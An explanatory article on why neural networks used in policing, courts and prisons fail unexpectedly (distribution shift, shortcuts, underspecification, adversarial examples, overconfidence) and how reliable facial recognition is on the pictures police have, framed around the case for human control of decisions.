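# Brittle neural networks and human oversight of automated decisions in criminal justice

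## What are neural networks, and where does criminal justice use them?

A neural network is a computer model made of many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure fits the weights to examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Police forces, courts and prisons use neural networks to search for faces, look for guns in camera footage and draft documents. The networks often do these jobs well on average, but they can fail abruptly on inputs that look ordinary to a person, and these inputs are hard to predict. Many people therefore conclude that a person should control any decision about someone's liberty.

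Some computer scientists hold the same view. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input*, told the research agency of the US Justice Department that AI should at most make recommendations to human decision-makers and never replace a judge. Unexpected failure is only part of their reasoning. They also stress that a system works from partial information about a defendant, and that the defendant must be able to contest the grounds for detention. In a later version of the argument, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, compare an opaque system to a witness whom the defence cannot cross-examine. These objections would apply even to a system that never failed abruptly. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic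 decision-making tools*, make a constitutional argument that would also apply to such a system. They argue that a custody officer's authority over a suspect comes from the public, through law, rather than from expertise, as an engineer's authority over a bridge does, and that it needs legal limits whatever tools the officer uses.

The argument from unexpected failure is therefore one of several for human control. It holds only if the tools in use fail in this way and a person in charge can catch the failures.

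### From a picture to a flag

In a school camera system that looks for guns, each image reaches the network as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of its pixels. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces a single score between 0 and 1.

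Before training, the weights are random, so the score is useless. Training needs a large set of images that people have labelled "gun" or "no gun". For each image, the training program computes the score and then a loss, which measures how far the score is from the label. One standard loss for an image that does show a gun is −ln(s), where s is the score. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.3 gives about 1.2. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this many times across the whole set of images.

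*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing (Relins and Birks, 2026), points out that a purpose-built system of this kind has a definition of correctness from the start, because it is trained by shrinking the gap between its output and the desired one. But the finished network may have millions of weights, and they do not correspond to rules that a person could read. A developer can measure how often the network is right without knowing what in the image it depends on.

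Developers measure the error rate on a test set, a second collection of labelled images. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), the error rate in use will probably be close to the rate in the test if the test set is large, the developers did not use it in training, and future inputs come from the same kind of source. If the source changes, the test result no longer supports that expectation. The paper gives the example of a spam filter that works on emails from 1995 but may fail on emails from 2017.

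Somebody has to pick a threshold for the score, say 0.8, and the software then flags every image that scores above it. The score looks like a probability but need not be one, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that four out of five such images show a gun.

### Errors and brittleness

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the system processes 10,000 images in a day and that five of them show a gun. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags 24 images, four of which show a gun. The other 20 flags are false positives, and the one gun it doesn't flag is a false negative. With the threshold at 0.95, the system might flag only eight images, three of them with guns, which leaves five false positives and two false negatives. The higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses one more gun. Whether that is better depends on how harmful it is to miss a gun and how harmful it is to send armed police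 to a school by mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, similarly argue that data cannot settle the cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk" defendants, because it is a choice about values.

The invented system also shows why a headline accuracy figure can mislead. At the lower threshold, it classifies 9,979 of the 10,000 images correctly, or 99.8 percent, yet five out of six flags are wrong. A system that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate, at 99.95 percent.

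Gun-detection software from the company Omnilert has made both kinds of error. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) describes how the software flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, and armed police responded. In Nashville, the software missed a handgun during a school shooting.

A model is brittle if it is accurate on familiar inputs but fails sharply after a change that would not mislead a competent person. The camera network is brittle if it handles thousands of crisp packets correctly but gives 0.97 to one because the light catches a fold in the foil, since a security guard would still see a crisp packet. A wrong score for a dark blur that the guard could not make out either would be an error, but not evidence of brittleness. Brittleness arises because a model can learn any features that accompany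 the label in training, whether or not they are relevant. The Baltimore alert looks like brittleness, but one alert cannot establish it. Even a robust model will produce false alarms if the threshold is low, so we would need to know how the software scores other packets in other light.

### From patrol to parole

Warren and colleagues, researchers at RAND, compiled their survey for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation. It covers tools in daily use, pilots, and products that are only on sale, so inclusion doesn't show that a tool is common. But the survey does give a fair picture of the tools that may be used in a case as it moves through the system.

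The older tools for police patrols forecast crime. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, used records of past crimes to predict where the next ones would occur. Los Angeles abandoned it, and an analysis in Plainfield, New Jersey, found a success rate below 0.5 percent. These forecasts mostly use conventional statistics of place and time. Newer tools use sensors. Microphone systems such as ShotSpotter pick out and locate sounds that resemble gunfire, cameras read licence plates, and video software scans for weapons, fights or loitering. Video weapon detection belongs to computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, where neural networks are now the usual method.

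Neural networks currently matter most in investigation. Face search compares a picture of an unknown person with a gallery, the set of stored face images, and returns possible matches as leads. Clearview AI sells such a service to police, and the FBI's national biometric system includes face recognition. Warren and colleagues attribute the large gains in biometric matching over the past decade to deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers. Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, are now used as well. The Council on Criminal Justice has published a case study of tools that draft incident reports from the audio of officers' body-worn cameras. Some of these tools use general-purpose models, which can be prompted to do almost any task. Forensic DNA software such as STRmix is statistical and does not use neural networks.

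In 2017, police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) for use between arrest and charge. It sorted people in custody by whether they were likely to commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or none within two years, and those in the middle group could be offered an alternative to prosecution. As Scantamburlo and colleagues explain, HART was a random forest, which took the most common result from 509 decision trees, each a chain of if-then questions about factors such as age and criminal record. Senior officers helped decide which kind of error the tool should be more likely to make. As a result, it made roughly two "cautious errors", rating someone's risk too high, for every "dangerous error", rating it too low. Prosecutors can now buy evidence software that summarises transcripts and picks out key moments in recordings.

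Many American judges receive a score at bail hearings from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The best-known instrument for sentencing is COMPAS, a commercial product that courts in Wisconsin have used. Judges also have access to language models, and professional guidelines from 2025 permit AI for legal research and drafting routine orders.

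Prisons and parole boards use a mixture of neural networks and other tools. The federal prison service scores inmates' risk of reoffending with an instrument called PATTERN. Securus Technologies, which runs telephone systems for prisons and jails, trained language models on years of recorded calls and has piloted them to flag conversations about planned crimes. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest. According to Warren and colleagues, Oklahoma has piloted check-ins for people on parole and probation that combine face and fingerprint scans with location tracking.

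### Risk scores are mostly not neural networks

COMPAS and the PSA do not work like a face search, though they appear in nearly every discussion of AI in the courts. Part of the confusion comes from broad official definitions. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) follows federal guidance under which no system is too simple to count as AI, and RAND's survey is also deliberately broad. A broad definition suits a regulator, who may want the same openness from a simple formula as from a complex model, but it is a poor guide to how a tool fails.

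The PSA is close to a points table with nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers seem to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. The company behind COMPAS discloses little, but researchers who tried to reconstruct the tool found something close to a linear regression, in which each factor adds to or subtracts from a total. Both tools resemble the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a questionnaire-based instrument from the 1990s that is among the most widely used in the world for sentencing and probation. Yeung and Harkens date statistical scoring of offenders to the late 1920s.

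Advanced machine learning is rare in criminal risk assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed case, the random forest in Pennsylvania. Their review focuses on the United States, and HART would be a second case, but neither is a neural network. This rarity makes sense because neural networks are most useful for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, sound and text, whereas a risk instrument uses only a few facts, such as age, pending charges and criminal history. Bliss and colleagues judge that neural networks and random forests would improve crime prediction modestly at best. They also find that the transparent PSA is as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS. Given one defendant who will be rearrested and one who will not, each instrument rates the first as higher risk about two times in three.

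These scores are often wrong, but not in the same way as an image network. In a points table, a change in one factor moves the total by only that factor's weight, and a defence lawyer can redo the sum on paper. An image network has no such limit that a person can read off. The typical fault in a points table is a consistent error. Bliss and colleagues report that among released defendants whose PSA score is 6, the rearrest rate in San Francisco is double the rate in Kentucky or Kansas. A judge who reads the score the same way in both places will therefore consistently misjudge one group, which is a serious defect but one that a local audit can find.

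Studies of COMPAS and the PSA are therefore good evidence about the oversight half of the argument for human control, because they can show what judges do with a machine's advice, but they are hardly any evidence about the other half, that neural networks are brittle. Likewise, a false match in a face search is not evidence against the PSA.

In 2024 the Department of Justice described AI in criminal justice as mostly conventional statistics, with computer vision and language tools becoming more common. The department's 2025 inventory lists 50 uses of AI at the FBI, more than double the previous number, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. The count gives little indication of how many of these uses involve neural networks or how much each is used.

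### Deciding, recommending and flagging

Scantamburlo and colleagues separate a classifier's output from the consequential decision that a person usually takes after consulting it. The degree of separation varies widely, even within one technology. When police take a full set of fingerprints at a station, software often does the comparison without a human examiner, unless prosecutors want to offer the prints as evidence. Without an examiner, the system in effect decides who the person is. When the print comes from a door handle and may be smudged or partial, a trained examiner usually reviews it. The PSA recommends, in that it gives a judge an estimate but leaves the decision to the judge. A gun detector or a face search only flags an image or a name for attention, and what happens next depends on who receives the flag and how fast they act.

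Warren and colleagues label each tool in their survey as fully automated, as requiring human review, or as decision support, and they describe both of the last two as having a "human in the loop". The phrase is more useful if it covers only arrangements in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect. A judge who sees a risk score is making her own decision rather than approving an output, and how much the score influences her has to be tested by experiment. Warren and colleagues observe that nominally advisory scores often shape the outcome.

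Monitoring is a weaker check than approval, though official descriptions may call both human oversight. A person who monitors watches many outputs at once, and each takes effect unless they step in. An examiner who must sign off a fingerprint match has to look at it, but an operator with two hundred camera feeds can let an alert go through by doing nothing.

Even strict approval cannot catch what a system fails to flag. In the invented school above, a guard who checks every alert sees 24 images and can throw out the 20 false ones, but the fifth gun is not among the 24. To find it, the guard would have to look through the other 9,976 images, which is the work the school bought the software to avoid.

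## Why do neural networks fail on inputs that look ordinary?

Training makes a network's answers agree with the labels on the training images, but it doesn't directly constrain the answers on any other image. The network is usually right about images very similar to the training ones too. For the rest, the answer is whatever the weights happen to compute, and a person often cannot tell by looking which kind of image they have. Researchers have identified at least five overlapping mechanisms behind the resulting failures, and a single failure can involve several of them.

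### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Suppose the developers of the school gun detector collected all their images from new cameras on bright days. The weights would then suit sharp, well-lit images. A guard would hardly notice the difference in footage shot through a scratched lens on a wet afternoon, but the pixel values are different, and so are the sums that the first layer passes on. The later layers then receive combinations of numbers that their weights were never adjusted to handle.

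D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network classified 75.9 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 19.7 percent of the same photographs when they were heavily pixelated and 10.0 percent when they had motion blur. A change in brightness reduced accuracy much less, to 60.7 percent. These were the harshest settings in a standard set of corruptions, so milder ones would reduce accuracy less. But blur and poor light are common in the pictures police have of suspects' faces.

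Networks can also fail on uncorrupted photographs that show familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar settings and positions. The network was right on only 25.9 percent of photographs from ObjectNet, a collection of such images. The comparison with its 75.9 percent on ordinary photographs is rough, because ObjectNet covers only 113 of the ImageNet categories. A larger network that had first trained on a far bigger collection scored 86.2 percent on the ordinary photographs, 55.5 percent on the pixelated ones and 52.0 percent on ObjectNet. More data and a bigger model therefore narrowed the gap considerably, but pixelation still lowered the larger network's accuracy by about 30 points.

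### Shortcuts

A shift does the most damage when it removes something the network was relying on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows in pastures but misses them on beaches. Most cows in the training images stood on grass, so grass was a good predictor of "cow".

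The researchers also trained a small network on a deliberately simple task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate those pictures perfectly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, it was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, because it had relied on position. The researchers had wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

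Good design can prevent a particular shortcut. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way. But convolutional networks take other shortcuts, and tend to rely more on surface texture than on overall shape. A standard one classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

Tools meant for serious use have failed in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff placed on the scan. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. A gun detector could make a similar mistake. If most of the guns in its training images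 are dark objects in an outstretched hand, it could do well on those images by detecting any dark object held that way, and it would then mistake a phone for a gun.

Collecting more images does not reliably help, because many of these associations are real. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a collection a hundred times larger will show more cows on grass. People also use context, and recognise an object faster where they expect to find it, but Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context worsens people's answers much less than networks'.

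### Underspecification

Some shortcuts are hard for any training procedure to avoid. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the test. But their main finding is that networks trained in the same way often have different faults, which would not happen if all shortcuts were like this one.

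"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on the test set. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how many days the person stays infectious. If the early data show growth of 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits them just as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But in the standard model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 5 percent.

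A neural network has millions of weights instead of two, so far more combinations fit the training data. The combination a developer gets depends partly on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines such things as the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. On ordinary photographs the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so one copy could easily score 15 percent and another 24. The researchers found no reliable correlation between a copy's scores on ordinary and corrupted images, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the sturdier copies.

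The size of this effect varies. On ObjectNet the copies' accuracies differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the seed mattered far less there than the shift. But networks that fail equally often can still fail on different pictures. Any two copies gave different answers to about half of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16 percent of the ordinary ones.

In a study of eye scans in the same paper, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. They then tested the networks on a type of camera that was missing from the training data, the same kind of change a police force makes when it buys replacement cameras. Accuracy varied more between the networks on the new camera than on the standard test. The confidence scores of two networks behaved almost identically on the familiar cameras but quite differently on the new one.

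Language models show the pattern too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The researchers then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation matched US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more heavily than others despite nearly identical test scores.

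Simple statistical models can fail this way too. In the paper, 1,000 nearly equivalent versions of a linear model that predicts a medical trait from genes performed very differently from one another on a population outside the training data. A risk score for defendants could in principle have the same problem, but when its nine factors are published, an outsider can at least see which version the designers chose.

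### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to describe them in neural networks. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see.

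In one experiment, each pixel in images of handwritten digits had a value from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51 percent of them right. Targeted changes about one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy down to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only simple algebra. Take a model with a single layer, which computes one weighted sum of n pixels:

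z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), then turns z into a probability. Now change every pixel by a small amount e. Make the pixel darker if its weight is positive and brighter if its weight is negative. Each term then falls by e times the size of its weight, whatever the sign, and all the small falls add up. In total, z falls by

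e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × n × m

where m is the mean absolute weight. With 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and e = 0.02, z falls by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. If z was 1 before the change, it is now −1, and the probability drops from 73 percent to 27 percent. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which few people would notice.

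Random noise is much less harmful because most of its effects on z cancel out. If each pixel moves by 0.02 in a random direction and all the weights have the same size, the typical change in z is e × m × √n, or 0.02 in this example. That is a hundred times smaller than the targeted change, and it moves the probability by less than half a percentage point.

Such small changes can move z this far mainly because the network has so many inputs. With only nine inputs, as in the Public Safety Assessment, changing each by 0.02 would move z by 2 only if the mean weight were about 11, instead of 0.01. A defendant's number of convictions is also a whole number, so nobody can change it by 0.02.

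Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a single-layer model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. When they raised or lowered each pixel's value by 0.25, the digits remained readable, but the error rate rose to 99 percent. For networks with many layers, they applied the calculus used in training to the pixels, to find whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel's value would raise the loss. They then changed every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raised it. One such network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

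Researchers dispute whether the linear explanation holds for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for calculating exactly how a network's output changes along a straight line from one image to another. If the linear explanation held, the output should change at a steady rate between an image and its adversarial version. In practice, the rate varied more along that line than in a random direction. The derivation is exact for single-layer models, but for deep networks it is probably best taken as an illustration of how tiny changes can add up over thousands of inputs. The attack works on deep networks whether or not the explanation is right. Theorists are still working on the question, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

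Adversarial examples are unlikely to arise by accident, because random noise mostly cancels out. They matter in criminal justice because some people have a motive to make them. An attacker may not need access to the exact network. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, then tested them on another trained on entirely different examples. When they enlarged the changes somewhat, the second network got between 22 and 50 percent of the digits wrong, depending on the pair of networks, compared with about 3 percent after random noise of the same size. Someone who wants to evade a camera usually cannot edit its pixels, but can change what it films, for instance by wearing or covering something. This is harder than altering a file, because the effect has to survive changes in angle, distance and light.

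### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

These failures would be easier to catch if the network's confidence score dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong, because a reviewer could then concentrate on the low scores. This requires calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured calibration by sorting a network's answers into groups with similar confidence. They compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, then averaged the gaps. On small photographs in 100 categories, the average gap was 4.9 percentage points for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and 16.5 points for a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet but much too confident.

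The loss formula may explain why networks become overconfident. Raising the score for the correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.1 to about 0.01, so once a large network gets nearly every training image right, the training program can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores up. The network then gives the same high scores on new images, where it makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues saw this pattern during training, though they do not claim to have proved its cause. While confidence was rising faster than accuracy, errors on new images still fell from 29 to 27 percent, which gives a developer who looks only at accuracy a reason to keep training.

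Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the most recent image models of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that distribution shift worsened their calibration less. Neural networks are therefore not overconfident as a rule. Guo and colleagues corrected confidence scores after training with a single adjustment, but their method assumes that the new images come from the same source as the old ones.

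*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines images from a very different source. Its theorem covers the common kind of network whose layers replace negative sums with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input. Multiplying all the values of almost any input by a larger and larger number eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score for each category changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. Confidence depends on that gap. With two categories, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73 percent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent. The network therefore approaches complete confidence as the input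 moves away from anything in its training data, whereas a careful person would become less confident.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because it requires scaling an input up without limit and a pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories of animals and vehicles. It was right on about 91 percent of the test photographs, with an average confidence of 94.9 percent. Then they gave it photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten categories. Its average confidence was 80 percent, whereas complete uncertainty would have been 10 percent. On images of random noise, its average confidence was 82.5 percent. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95 percent of the proper test photographs would also have accepted 78 percent of the house numbers.

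Adjusting the scores afterwards does not remove the effect the theorem describes, but changing the network itself can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one "none of these" category is enough to stop confidence from rising without limit.

### How robust are current models?

Most of these experiments used old networks. Much current research is on vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. A police analyst could ask such a model what a person in a video is carrying. These models were trained on far more images than ResNet-50 was, so the older results may not apply to them.

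Limited evidence from 2026 suggests that the weakness has persisted. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that models with strong results on familiar kinds of image may do much worse with unusual lighting, unusual viewpoints or specialised material such as medical images. It also notes that most benchmarks use everyday photographs like those the models trained on, and rarely vary the wording of the question. One useful test is to edit an image so that the correct answer changes, for instance by moving an object to the other side of the scene, but models often give the same answer as before.

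*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tries to measure the problem systematically by testing 11 vision-language models from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) on 133 ways of degrading or transforming an image. It was motivated by the view that researchers know much less about the robustness of these models than about that of older image classifiers. All four families have openly published weights, so the results don't establish how the largest commercial models behave. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites this and earlier benchmarks as evidence that performance can be fragile when the image changes. It describes them as mainly testing perception, so it also tests meaningful distractions that can disrupt a model's reasoning about an image.

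Shortcuts are also a problem in robotics, where related models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) introduces a training method meant to discourage shortcuts and tests it under visual changes absent from training, such as different backgrounds and lighting. The new method succeeded in 69.1 percent of attempts, compared with 57.7 percent for the next-best method. Training the basic model on the same varied images did not produce the same gain. This is progress, but the new method still failed in about three attempts out of ten, and some of those failures may have had nothing to do with the visual changes. None of these studies tested a police product. They give reason to suspect that a new system is brittle, but a particular gun detector or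 face search would have to be tested to find out whether it is.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is an average over the test images, so a rare kind of image barely affects it. Suppose a gun detector gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right, an accuracy of 99 percent. Ten of the images show someone holding a shiny food packet, and it gets all ten wrong. Without those ten, its accuracy would be 99.1 percent, so nobody would notice the problem from the overall figure. If the detector is then installed at a school next to a shop, where one image in five shows such a packet, and it performs as before on everything else, it will be wrong about 21 percent of the time.

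Adversarial examples are an extreme case. Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network could do so well on a test set if almost every ordinary image had a misleading one very close to it. They suggested a comparison with the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. There is a rational number as close as you like to any point on a line, yet the chance that a randomly chosen point is rational is zero. In the same way, misleading images might lie close to every test image and still almost never turn up in a random sample. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such images occur.

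Ordinary measurement error is much easier to handle than the errors of a brittle network. If a speed gun reads up to two miles an hour too high or too low, the police can subtract two from every reading without knowing which ones are off. A local audit can find the uneven rearrest rates behind the Public Safety Assessment's scores because the score takes few values and each covers many defendants. A brittle network's error rate depends on features of the image that nobody has listed, and its confidence score may give no warning, so subtracting a fixed margin cannot correct for its errors.

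Brittleness can still be measured once somebody has thought of the right condition to test. The 19.7 percent figure for pixelated photographs is as reliable as the 75.9 percent figure for ordinary ones. Engineers use the term "stress test" for a test on inputs chosen or altered to expose a weakness. A stress test can cover only the changes its designers thought of, and its result applies only to the network they tested. If a supplier retrains a gun detector, the new version may match the old one's headline accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point but behave quite differently in rain, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs. A police force that relies on a stress test would therefore need to repeat it after each retraining.

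## How reliable is facial recognition on the pictures police have?

The best face-search systems almost always find the right person from a sharp photograph taken from the front, provided that person is in the gallery of photographs being searched. Police often have only a frame from a shop's security camera, and they may not know whether the culprit is in the gallery. Because neural networks are brittle, a poor picture can make the search fail. The search will also fail to find the culprit if they aren't in the gallery, however good the network is.

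### From a face to a list of candidates

Suppose a detective has a picture of a burglar from a doorbell camera. Facial recognition software finds the face and adjusts its position and size. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers trained it to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photographs of different people.

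The software compares the burglar's vector with the stored vector of every photograph in the gallery and gives each photograph a match score. One common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the vectors had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have a length of 5, and their score would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The software then sorts the gallery by score.

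Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways to use the sorted list. Police can ask for a fixed number of candidates, say the top eight, however low they score. Or they can set a threshold score, and the software may then return no candidates.

A search that always returns a fixed number of candidates will do so even if the burglar has never been arrested and his picture is not in the gallery. All eight candidates are then the wrong person, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in such searches at 100 percent. A threshold protects against this only if users do not lower it. In an example based on Clearview AI's service, Grother shows a search that returns nothing at a threshold of 45. When the user lowers the threshold to 42, the same search returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and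 42.8.

There may be a way to tell when the culprit is missing from the gallery. Bhatta and Dhakal (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, make use of the several photographs a gallery often holds of the same person. If the top candidate is the burglar, his other photographs should also rank high, whereas a chance lookalike's will probably be further down. The researchers trained a classifier on these ranks and report that it works even when the burglar's picture is blurred or shows him in sunglasses. It can't help with a candidate who has only one photograph in the gallery.

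### Why a 93 percent match is not a 93 percent chance of guilt

Match scores have no common scale. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored them 0.41, and a 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored them 6,804. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on either algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same photographs 0.56, too low to count as a match, because about one in 500 pairs of different people reach that score. A score displayed as "93%" is still only a position on that developer's scale.

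To find the probability that a match is right, we also need to know how many faces the software searched. Let f be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N comparisons in a gallery avoid one with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

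1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the false match rate f is one in a million per comparison, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 percent in a gallery of 10,000 faces, 10 percent in a gallery of 100,000, and 63 percent in a gallery of one million. In a gallery of 12 million, a false match is practically certain, and the average search produces 12.

Real comparisons are not fully independent, since a burglar's brother is far more likely to match than a stranger. Grother also notes that with some algorithms the chance of a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. With the others, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold. Keeping the chance of a false match at 1 percent in a gallery of one million would require an f of one in 100 million, and a threshold that strict will miss more culprits.

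The chance that the culprit is in the gallery matters too. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that this chance is 50 percent, that the search finds a culprit who is there 95 times in 100, and that f is one in a million. In a gallery of one million, 1,000 such searches would produce about 475 correct matches and 1,000 false ones, so about a third of the matches would be right. In a gallery of 10,000, the same searches would produce about 10 false matches, and about 98 percent of the matches would be right, even though the burglar's score could be the same in both galleries.

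Even a correct match establishes only who is in the picture, and that person might be a neighbour walking past. Searching a larger gallery can also affect later evidence, because it is likely to contain closer lookalikes. Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, found that when a photo lineup includes the top result of a search, a larger gallery makes witnesses more likely to pick the wrong person and more confident in that choice.

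### Results on good pictures

Leading algorithms do well on good pictures. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using other photographs of himself. The portrait came first, with a high score, even when he used a picture taken 17 years later or one in full profile. A few harder pictures still failed. Grother tested only his own face, but NIST's large tests also found high accuracy. An earlier Idemia algorithm was right for 99.88 percent of mugshots in a test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says that its algorithm now ranks first in most of NIST's scenarios, including that one. This is the vendor's own claim, and a ranking on mugshots says little about how well an algorithm handles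 security footage.

British police search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test, which examined the Cognitec algorithm police were using at the time. The laboratory searched a gallery of about 180,000 photographs for 401 volunteers, using 3,513 pictures of them. The right person came first in 3,510 searches, or 99.91 percent.

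Those pictures were much better than a typical frame from a security camera. Every face was in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook any blurred ones. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. The result shows that the algorithm works on good pictures, which is useful when police have a clear image from social media, but the result does not apply to a blurred figure in a car park.

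Even with good pictures, a threshold strict enough to prevent false matches also rejects some correct ones. When the laboratory set the threshold at 0.9, searches for people who were not in the gallery produced no false matches, but the share of correct matches fell from 99.9 to 91.9 percent. NIST (2019) described a similar problem with the algorithms of that time. For at least 5 percent of images, the right photograph often came first, but its score was too low to distinguish it from a false match by score alone. A detective who wants to find those people therefore has a reason to ask for a list of candidates and have somebody look through it.

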